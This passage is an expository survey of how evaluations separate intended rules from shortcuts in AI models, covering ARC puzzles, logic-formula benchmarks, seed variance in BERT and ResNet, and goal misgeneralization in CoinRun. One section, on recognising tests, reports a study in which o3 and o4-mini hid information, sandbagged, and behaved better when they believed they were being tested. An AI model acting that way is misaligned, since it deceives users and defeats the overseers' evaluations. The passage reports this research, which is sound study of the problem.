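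The examples may leave so few plausible answers that a solver can guess the right one, even though there are $10^{100}$ ways to colour a 10 × 10 grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle whose answer seems to need a cyan line either at the top or on the right. A solver that guesses between the two will be right about half the time.

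In a 2024 contest, the organisers offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of 100 private puzzles. The best entry solved about 54%, using a language model that continued to train during the test. On a different set of 100 unpublished puzzles, an early version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, had verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, so the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, can no longer distinguish between the leading models.

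Nearly all of these evaluations present the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, so replacing them with other symbols should not matter to a solver that uses the intended rules. Beger and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 at medium effort, writing "!" for 0, "?" for 1 and so on. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy on the public evaluation puzzles fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so these figures do not indicate the best current scores.

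The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the digits. Private puzzles can't expose this problem if they use the same digits. The experiment is preliminary, though, and grids of punctuation marks may simply be harder for a language model to read.

### Grading the rule as well as the grid

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, so in their main study Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as well as the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles from 2023 built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten sets of example pairs, and each set has three new grids to solve, for a total of 480 puzzles.

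Three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered each puzzle once in each setting, giving a grid and a rule in words. The researchers classified a rule as intended if it used the concept the designers intended, as unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and as incorrect if it did not fit them.

One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours and, if there is more than one, take the one with the second-smallest digit. This rule fits every example and gave the right answer for the new grid, but it ignores the colours' positions.

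In another puzzle, the solver must find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works for the examples and all three new grids, so testing on the puzzle's other held-out grids would not have revealed the flaw either. The rule would fail on a stack whose bottom shape filled a larger share of its rectangle than another shape did.

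The table gives the results at medium effort with access to Python. The middle column includes every intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. For text, this column combines the researchers' separate percentages for right and wrong grids.

| Solver and input | Right grid | Stated the intended rule | Share of right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 27.2% |
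| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 27.6% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| People, images | 73% | at least 54% | 7.3% |

On text, o3 matched people's accuracy, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. o3's grid score was also 20 points higher than Claude's, although the two models stated the intended rule equally often. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times without Python, the two models were again nearly level, at 59.9% and 59.0%.

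When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. The researchers found such visual errors in 49% of the o3 answers they could assess, and in 77% of Gemini's. Someone who looked only at the grids would overestimate how often o3 finds the intended rule from text and underestimate how often it finds it from images.

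Writing out a grid is a separate skill, even when the input is text. For the concept "clean up", the solver has to remove stray cells and copy everything else exactly, and o3 scored 47% compared with 89% for people. The answer for "count" is often a short row of cells, and o3 scored 80% compared with 61% for people. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% on text, but it would have scored 72.5% if the scorers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

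### How much the stated rules prove

The human figures come from an earlier study, which recorded people's rules only when their grids were right. About 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. In the extreme case where all of them were shortcuts, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The gap between people and models is therefore less certain than it looks from the headline figures.

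Classifying the rules also takes judgement. When four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average. The models' answers also varied across the repeated runs, and a model's three rules for the same puzzle all received the same classification in only 54–56% of cases. The percentages therefore describe a general tendency, and a single rule is weak evidence of how a model usually handles that puzzle.

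A model's stated rule might also differ from whatever produced its grid. Beger and colleagues checked whether the stated rules matched the grids. For every model, they matched in more than 92% of the cases that could be assessed, including those with wrong answers, so the models probably didn't write the rules independently of the grids. But a model that got its grid some other way could still write a rule that describes it, so the match doesn't prove that the model used the rule.

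The three models date from 2025, and the researchers did not test them at high effort. Newer models may rely on fewer shortcuts. A higher grid score would not show that they do, because in this study the model with the best grid score on text also had one of the highest shares of shortcuts.

### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and the puzzle's designer doesn't state which one they intended. A solver that finds an unintended rule therefore hasn't made a logical error. Beger and colleagues accept this and don't call such rules incorrect.

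Chollet tried to deal with the problem by stating in advance what a solver may assume. ARC puzzles rely on objects, small numbers and basic geometry, and the solver should prefer a simple combination of these to a complicated one. People seem to share these assumptions. For 476 of the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, at least one person stated the intended rule, so the examples are usually enough for someone who makes these assumptions.

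But the people saw coloured pictures. A model that sees digits has some reason to notice that 8 is larger than 3, and people might use the same shortcuts if they saw digits. Nobody has tested this. The models' results on images suggest that the digits are not the whole explanation. Of the models' rules that fitted the examples, an average of about 27% were unintended on images, compared with 30% on text. This comparison is imperfect because a model with Python can convert a picture into numbers, and it can be hard to tell a shortcut from a misread picture.

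The researchers reply mainly that others had already treated high scores on these same digit grids as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their results count against that inference, but they don't show that the models can't find the intended rules. A model that could find both the intended rule and an alternative might have had no reason to prefer the intended one.

### Longer formulas and new cases

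If a model has to write its rule as a logical formula, a computer can check the rule on as many new cases as the tester likes. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives models several small "worlds", each with up to a dozen objects. Objects can have the properties P and Q, and two kinds of arrows, R and S, can connect them. Some objects in each world are labelled, and the model has to write one formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world.

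A harder problem might use the following rule, where $x$ is the object in question:

$$\forall y\,(R(x,y) \rightarrow \exists z\, S(y,z))$$

The rule labels $x$ if every object that $x$ reaches by an R arrow has an S arrow to something. A common mistake on problems like this is to write a rule about at least one object that $x$ reaches when the intended rule is about all of them.

The program that generates the visible worlds keeps a list of about 1,500 rival formulas and adds a world only if it eliminates at least one remaining rival, so the visible worlds are not a random sample. The program also discards problems that a very simple formula could solve. Even so, a formula can fit all the visible worlds by treating them case by case, as a pupil might describe the addition table with a separate rule for each row.

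Batzoglou therefore tested each successful formula on five new worlds per problem, using the formula that had generated the problem to label them. The table compares formulas at most one symbol longer than the generating formula with those that are longer by more than one symbol.

| Model | Problems solved, out of 375 | New worlds matched by short formulas | New worlds matched by longer formulas |
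|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 93.6% | 56.9% |

The difference could arise because models write long formulas for hard problems, or because some short formulas are exact copies of the reference, which match every new world by definition. To rule out both, Batzoglou compared formulas for the same problem and left out exact copies. The compact formulas still matched 86.9% of the new worlds, while the bloated ones matched only 12.5%.

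This agrees with the guarantee for short rules, but the design of the experiment also favours short formulas. The references came from about 200 fairly simple templates, so a short formula had a good chance of being equivalent to the right one. Being short would have helped less if the generator had used long, irregular rules.

In a second set of 200 problems, the formula must match the labels in seven or eight worlds and must not match them exactly in two or three others. GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of these, but its short formulas matched only 7.2% of new worlds and its longer ones 2.3%. The highest rate for short formulas from any model was 16.7%.

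These low figures don't show that the models reason badly, because many formulas fit all the evidence. The generator deliberately leaves a few rival formulas that fit the matching worlds, and the other worlds eliminate only formulas that reproduce a whole set of wrong labels exactly, which few do. The informed observer would match every new world, but a learner may be unable to tell which of the remaining formulas the designer chose.

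### Rules for exceptions

In *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026), a related benchmark, the model must write a formula that identifies the exceptions to a general rule. The rule might be that any object with an R arrow to something with property P normally has property Q, and some objects in the visible worlds break it. The formula is valid if every object it doesn't mark as an exception obeys the rule. A formula that marks every object is always valid, so the score also counts how many more exceptions the formula marks than necessary.

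Across 600 problems, GPT-5.4 had the fewest unnecessary exceptions, averaging 0.42 per visible world. But its formulas were also the longest, at about 66 symbols, and were valid on fresh worlds for only 25% of the problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner averaged 1.55 unnecessary exceptions per visible world, but its formulas were about 11 symbols long and were valid on fresh worlds for 81% of the problems. When several models had valid formulas for the same problem, 85% of the formulas no longer than the reference stayed valid on fresh worlds, compared with 28% of the longer ones.

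This is weaker evidence for short rules than the labelled worlds provide. A short formula can survive because it marks too many objects, just as a formula that marks everything always survives. Unnecessary exceptions per world rose by 0.95 for the shorter surviving formulas and by 0.52 for the longer ones. Batzoglou also notes that the fresh worlds are not an ordinary random sample of the same kind. The generator chose the visible worlds, but not the fresh ones, to rule out rival formulas.

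### Rules drawn at random

People tend to design puzzles with rules that other people find natural, and language models are trained on a lot of text about such rules. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) removes this advantage by choosing rules at random. Each rule is a three-state machine that reads a string of the letters a, b and c. Each letter moves the machine to some state, and each state outputs 0 or 1. There are only 78,786 such machines, so a computer can try them all.

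In one task, the model sees 30 strings that end in the output 1 and has to complete a new string so that it also ends in the output 1. In the other, it sees 29 letters, each followed by its output, and has to predict the output after the 30th letter. For example, if the rule is "1 if the number of a's so far is even, otherwise 0", the letters a, b, c, a give the outputs 0, 0, 0, 1.

The researchers compared language models with programs that find earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and copy what came next, without inferring the machine.

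| Method | Completing strings | Predicting outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every machine that fits | 100% | 96.4% |
| Copying after the same five symbols | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Copying after the same three symbols | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Best language model without hints | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| GPT-5 without hints | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, told what kind of rule to expect | 87.5% | 96.6% |
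| Random string, or always the same output | 53.3% | 68.9% |

The first row is close to the best score anyone could expect from the visible data. It is 100% on completing strings, so the examples nearly always contain enough information, and the models' errors are not caused by a flaw in the test. The copying programs beat every language model that had no hints, even though they don't use the rule and can't solve every problem of this kind, since the recent symbols may not reveal the machine's state.

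The hint raised GPT-5's score on predicting outputs to the level of the exhaustive search. The hint described a house with three rooms, where each door always leads to the same other room and the walls are red or green. GPT-5 still had to work out from the data which door led where. So it could find a particular rule once it knew what kind of rule to look for. When it was told only to think step by step, its score stayed at 83.6%. Even with the hint, it still scored slightly below the simple copying programs on completing strings.

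Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned many particular languages but no general theory of language. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5, at least for predicting outputs, given its result with the hint. They tested GPT-5 on only 30 machines. The model dates from August 2025, so current models might do better without help.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four older models on nine tasks, including parity and checking routes through a maze, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. On half the tasks, standard methods such as decision trees and copying the nearest example beat the models' average accuracy. That average covers several models and prompting styles, so the best combination may have done better, and the study left out reasoning models. With many examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference,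 which suggests that the models were relying on the examples. But accuracy dropped when the test items came from a different distribution, especially when the prompt asked the model to reason in steps.

### When the solver chooses the examples

In all these tests, someone else picks the examples, but in a 1960 experiment the psychologist Peter Wason let students pick their own. He told them that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one followed the rule. When they were confident, they announced their guess. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", and only 6 of the 29 students got it right with their first announcement.

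A typical guess was "even numbers rising by two". People tested it with triples that fitted it, such as 8-10-12, and kept hearing yes.

| Triple | "Even numbers rising by two" | "Numbers rising by two" | "Numbers in increasing order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1-3-5 | no | yes | yes |
| 1-2-10 | no | no | yes |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | no |

Every triple that fits the narrow guess also fits the real rule, so testing only those triples can't refute the guess. A person can discover that "even numbers rising by two" is too narrow only by trying a triple that breaks it, such as 1-2-10. Gold's language learner has the opposite problem, because its guesses are too broad.

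Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that it is often sensible to test triples that fit one's guess. If someone guesses "increasing order" and the rule is "rising by two", the triple 1-2-3 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it shows that the guess is wrong. The strategy fails when the real rule allows every triple that fits the guess and others too, and people were likely to make such guesses from Wason's starting example.

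Suppose a tester turned this into an ordinary held-out test, showing 2-4-6, 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 and asking about 30-32-34. Someone with the narrow guess would pass. If the tester asked about 1-2-10 instead, that person would fail, but could fairly object that nothing in the examples counted against the guess. A player in Wason's game couldn't make this objection, because they could have tried 1-2-10 at any time. The triples a player chooses show whether they look for evidence that could prove their guess wrong, which a test with fixed examples can't show.

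*WILT* (2024) gives language models the same game with a variety of hidden rules about three numbers. The best model at the time found 28% of them. Some models were better at proposing useful triples, and others at working out the rule from the answers. A tester can separate these abilities by giving one model's triples and answers to another. If the second model finds a rule that the first missed, the first had enough evidence but failed to interpret it.

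The tester can also count how many questions a model needs. Suppose the rule is "every number from some threshold upwards", with a threshold between 1 and 1,000. A model that always asks about the middle of the remaining range will find the threshold in ten questions. Asking about ten random numbers instead would leave about 170 possible thresholds on average. A model that announces the right threshold after 200 questions has found the rule but isn't good at looking for rules.

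A player must also decide when to stop. This decision can bring a penalty in the card game Eleusis, which Robert Abbott invented in 1956. The dealer thinks of a secret rule about which card may follow which, such as "a red card after an even one", and the players try to get rid of their cards. A card that breaks the rule stays on the table as evidence, and whoever played it has to draw more cards.

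A cautious player can do well at Eleusis without knowing the rule, by playing only cards that would be allowed under every rule that fits the plays so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator produces valid strings in a similar way. A later version of the game addresses this by letting a player who claims to know the rule become the "prophet", who judges the other players' cards in place of the dealer but is penalized at the first mistake. The prophet can't stick to safe cases, because the other players choose the cards.

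ARC has moved towards this kind of test. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the example pairs with small interactive games. They come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

A language model can score low in such games for reasons other than failing to infer the rules. It can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game it may lose track of its early moves and their results. A tester could check for this by giving the model a compact record of all its moves and asking it to predict what an untried move would do.

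## Models with the same score and different rules

A held-out score measures one trained model. A number called the *seed* determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training the same network on the same data with another seed produces a second model, which may have the same score as the first but follow a different rule.

### One hundred runs of the same training

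McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small layer that outputs the model's answer.

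On 9,815 held-out pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They all got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the models a test called HANS, which targets particular shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor" even though both sentences use the same words.

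| Test items | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Shared words, and the shortcut is right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A model that always used the shortcut would score 0% on each of the last three rows, and one that guessed would score 50%. Most of the models therefore used the shortcut much of the time, and even the best were only modestly better than guessing. The models relied on the shortcut to very different degrees, rather than dividing into some that had found the intended rule and others that had missed it. Nearly all of them failed on passive sentences.

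The ordinary test could not reveal these differences because it contains too few pairs like the swapped ones. If they made up 5% of the test, a 66-point difference on them would change the total score by 3.3 points, but the scores of all 100 models differed by at most 1.2 points.

McCoy and colleagues explain the variation by imagining a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the model's loss. Training moves downhill, and if many valleys are equally deep, the seed determines which one a run ends up in. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this picture. They sorted the same 100 models by whether a path between them stayed within a valley, and got essentially the same two groups as when sorting by scores on the word-overlap items.

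### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example has no neural network. It uses a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

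$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Here $N$ is the population, $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the rate at which it spreads, and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

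For example, all three of these epidemics start out doubling about every 2.3 days:

| $\beta$ | $D$ | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 40% |

If a forecaster withheld some random days from the first few weeks, all three would predict them equally well. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for $D$, and two forecasts that fitted the early data identically differed by orders of magnitude at the peak. Even though the equations were exactly right, the early data did not determine what would happen later. Real forecasters add outside information, such as how long patients carry the virus.

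The same thing happens with large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test poorly predicted its score on the altered photographs.

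D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair", the meaning shows that "she" is the mechanic, but a model might instead rely on how many mechanics are women. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then measured how closely each model's preferences followed the share of women in various occupations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so every model was influenced by the stereotype to some extent. But the correlations had almost no relation to accuracy, and comparing the models' test scores would not have shown which ones used the stereotype least.

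Underspecification also occurs in models much simpler than large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each formula could use a different variant from each group to represent the rest. The formulas did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds.

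A model can also learn a shortcut because the shortcut improves its score on ordinary held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the marks improves the score because they carry information about the doctors' judgement, so one would expect identically trained models to share the defect. With underspecification, the shortcut and the intended rule score equally well on ordinary held-out data, so separate runs can learn different rules.

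### Choosing among tied models

Comparing small differences in the ordinary score is a poor way to find any better models among those tied when the differences are due to luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 runs of fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT to recognise paraphrases. The runs in the top 15% on one held-out set did only 0.09 points better than average on another. The standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but the researchers estimate that it would have been only 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar items. The larger version of BERT had much more real variation between runs, an estimated 2.08 points.

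Choosing a model by a more demanding test may not solve the problem either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to a picture will not change a model's answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation between scores on the two sets was as low as 31%, so a developer who picked the best seed on the first set might have gained little.

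A tester can distinguish between rival rules by stating them and choosing items on which they disagree. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) did this with strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if its brackets are properly nested, as in "(())". The other only checks that it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so it also accepts "))((". The researchers tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. A score of 100% means that the model rejects all of these strings, as the nesting rule does, and a score of 0% means that it accepts them all, as the counting rule does. A score of 0% is therefore as informative as a score of 100%, provided that no third rule would give the same answers.

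Seeds don't always matter this much. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds each and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones. The results were mostly stable across seeds, and the few patterns that varied more also tended to have lower accuracy. Three seeds are too few to find a rare outcome, but the result is consistent with the idea that runs diverge mainly where the training data provide little evidence.

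### How the shortest rule can be a shortcut

Training with several seeds can reveal that different rules fit the data equally well, but only if the runs learn different rules. If the training method favours one of the rules, every run may learn the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues describe how this can happen when a learner is biased towards short rules.

The guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule holds even if that rule is not the intended one. Suppose the intended rule accepts any string that has some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data cover every string of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 are acceptable. A rule that lists these two strings and rejects everything else fits the data, and it can be shorter than a rule that counts. The learner may therefore reject 000111, even though it makes no mistakes on strings of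 up to four symbols.

A model that can see more text has more shortcuts available. Suppose a model evaluates add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is cut to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A *full-trace* model writes every step into one growing text and can read all of it. An *isolated-context* model starts a new text for each subproblem, sees only that subproblem, and passes back only the answer.

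The full-trace model can imitate the other model by ignoring the irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this with at most a fixed multiple of the parameters. Its guarantee on more data of the same kind is therefore almost as good as the other model's.

The full-trace learner can fail when the surrounding text changes. Suppose it has found a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that it must then get at least one familiar subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears by itself. If it got them all right, the same rule would fit the training data while reading only the current subproblem, so it would have to be shorter than itself, which is a contradiction.

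To test whether trained networks behave like this idealised learner, the researchers planted shortcuts in small transformers' training data. In one set of problems, the model first computes a digit $z$ deep inside the expression. It then squares $z$ twice and adds a second number, which the researchers chose so that the final answer is always $z$. For example, if $z$ is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which reduces to 1, and adding 2 gives 3. A full-trace model can get every training problem right by copying $z$ from earlier in its own output.

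The researchers changed the second number at random in the new problems. If it is 5 instead of 2, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The isolated-context model can't copy $z$, because $z$ is not in its input for the final addition.

| Planted shortcut | Full trace, problems like those in training | Full trace, new problems | Its new answers that match the shortcut | Isolated context, new problems |
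|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an earlier value | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Copy a value from a hidden step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Add the first three intermediate values | 100% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Check whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The fourth column is the strongest evidence because it shows that the wrong answers on the new problems are the ones the shortcut would produce. A low score alone could mean that the models were confused. The full-trace models had instead learned a definite rule that gave the same answers as the intended one on all or nearly all the ordinary held-out problems.

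Another experiment withheld from training all problems whose written steps were longer than 595 tokens. Both kinds of model scored at least 99.6% on held-out problems below that length. On problems 1.5 to 2 times that length, the full-trace model scored 14.2% and the isolated-context model 99.6%. This gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the full-trace model had never trained on positions beyond 595, which the isolated-context model rarely used. Like Shintani's addition networks, the full-trace model might have failed in unfamiliar positions even if it had learned the right steps.

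The comparison also depends on knowing which text is irrelevant. The researchers knew because they had designed the problems, but someone who does not know the rule may hide something the model needs. Isolating a subproblem also can't remove a shortcut within it, such as the one allowed by the list containing only 01 and 0011.

### The coin at the end of the level

A video-game experiment shows a similar tie between two goals. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to measure how well trained agents cope with new program-generated levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin at the far right. In reinforcement learning an agent learns from rewards, and here it gets one only for collecting the coin.

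If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that tries to get the coin earns the same reward as one that tries to reach that end. A developer could train an agent on 100,000 of these levels and test it on another 100,000 without learning which goal it pursues.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind and then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but it pursues something other than what earned the reward.

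An agent can still run into the coin by accident, so a high raw score doesn't show that it was looking for the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was less likely to die or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed somewhat less often than this, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

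In training, the right-hand end of the level always had a wall, so an agent that goes to the right-hand end might have learned to go to the wall or simply to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the *critic*, a separate part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values just before the wall. The two parts had been trained together on the same levels but had learned different substitutes for the coin.

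Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in repeated runs, so it did not depend on an unlucky seed. Nothing in the reward favoured the end of the level over the coin, but they suggest that "move right" is easier for networks to learn. Runs may therefore share a defect that the data did not reward, so agreement between them is not evidence that they learned the intended rule.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But a little variety wasn't enough in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear in a growing region around that corner. The agent kept using the location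 as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The target in training was always both yellow and a line, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. In the coin example, by contrast, people agree on the goal of the game.

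### When a model can recognise the test

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin because they controlled the whole game. It is much harder to vary whether the model is being tested, because every held-out item is part of a test. If a model can recognise tests, the rules "behave well" and "behave well during tests" may produce the same score on every held-out item.

This problem arose in a study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini not to take *covert actions*, such as hiding relevant information from a user or deliberately doing badly at a task to conceal an ability, by teaching them to reason from written principles against such behaviour. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training environments. The rate of covert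 actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

After the training, however, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. A rule to avoid covert actions would explain the results, but so would a rule to avoid them only in situations that look like tests. The second rule fits the withheld environments as well as the first, just as "go to the end" fits every new level with the coin in its usual place. More environments would not show which rule the models had learned if the models recognised those as tests too.

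The second rule has empirical support. The researchers found causal evidence that a model takes fewer covert actions when it believes it is being tested than when it does not.

Suppose o3 never acts covertly once it recognises a test, and the training changed only how often it recognises one. For this to explain the whole fall in covert action, from 13% to 0.4%, the share of tests that o3 fails to recognise would have to shrink to about a thirtieth of what it was. The models' written reasoning can't rule out a change that large, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The training may also have made o3 both more honest and better at noticing tests.

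OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote that they could not rule out that awareness of being tested had caused at least part of the fall. To measure how much of the fall it caused, a tester would need situations that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or reliable records of what the model does in real work.

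## Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An astronomer who has measured a planet's ellipse can use Kepler's rules to predict its position years ahead. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, where $G$ is a constant:

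$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

For a planet orbiting a star, Kepler's rules and Newton's law of gravity predict nearly the same positions. But Newton's law also gives the force on the planet, and it applies to tides, cannonballs and spacecraft that fire their engines. A held-out test of planets' positions alone can't show whether a model has learned Kepler's rules or Newton's law.

### A network that forecasts planets

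In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with one to ten planets each and stars of different masses. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Guessing that a planet will stay where it is also does well, because planets don't move far between observations. But the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

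They then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, with one planet per star, they used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's answers implied. They did this for five random samples of 1,000 answers.

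| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \times \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't even contain the distance.

The test is fair only if the network had enough information to work out the forces. Even someone who knows Newton's law can't calculate the force on a planet from its orbit alone, because a planet twice as heavy is pulled with twice the force and follows practically the same path, so the orbit gives almost no information about the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. If one of them is 8 at distance 1, for example, Newton's law gives a force of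 2 at distance 2, whatever the masses are.

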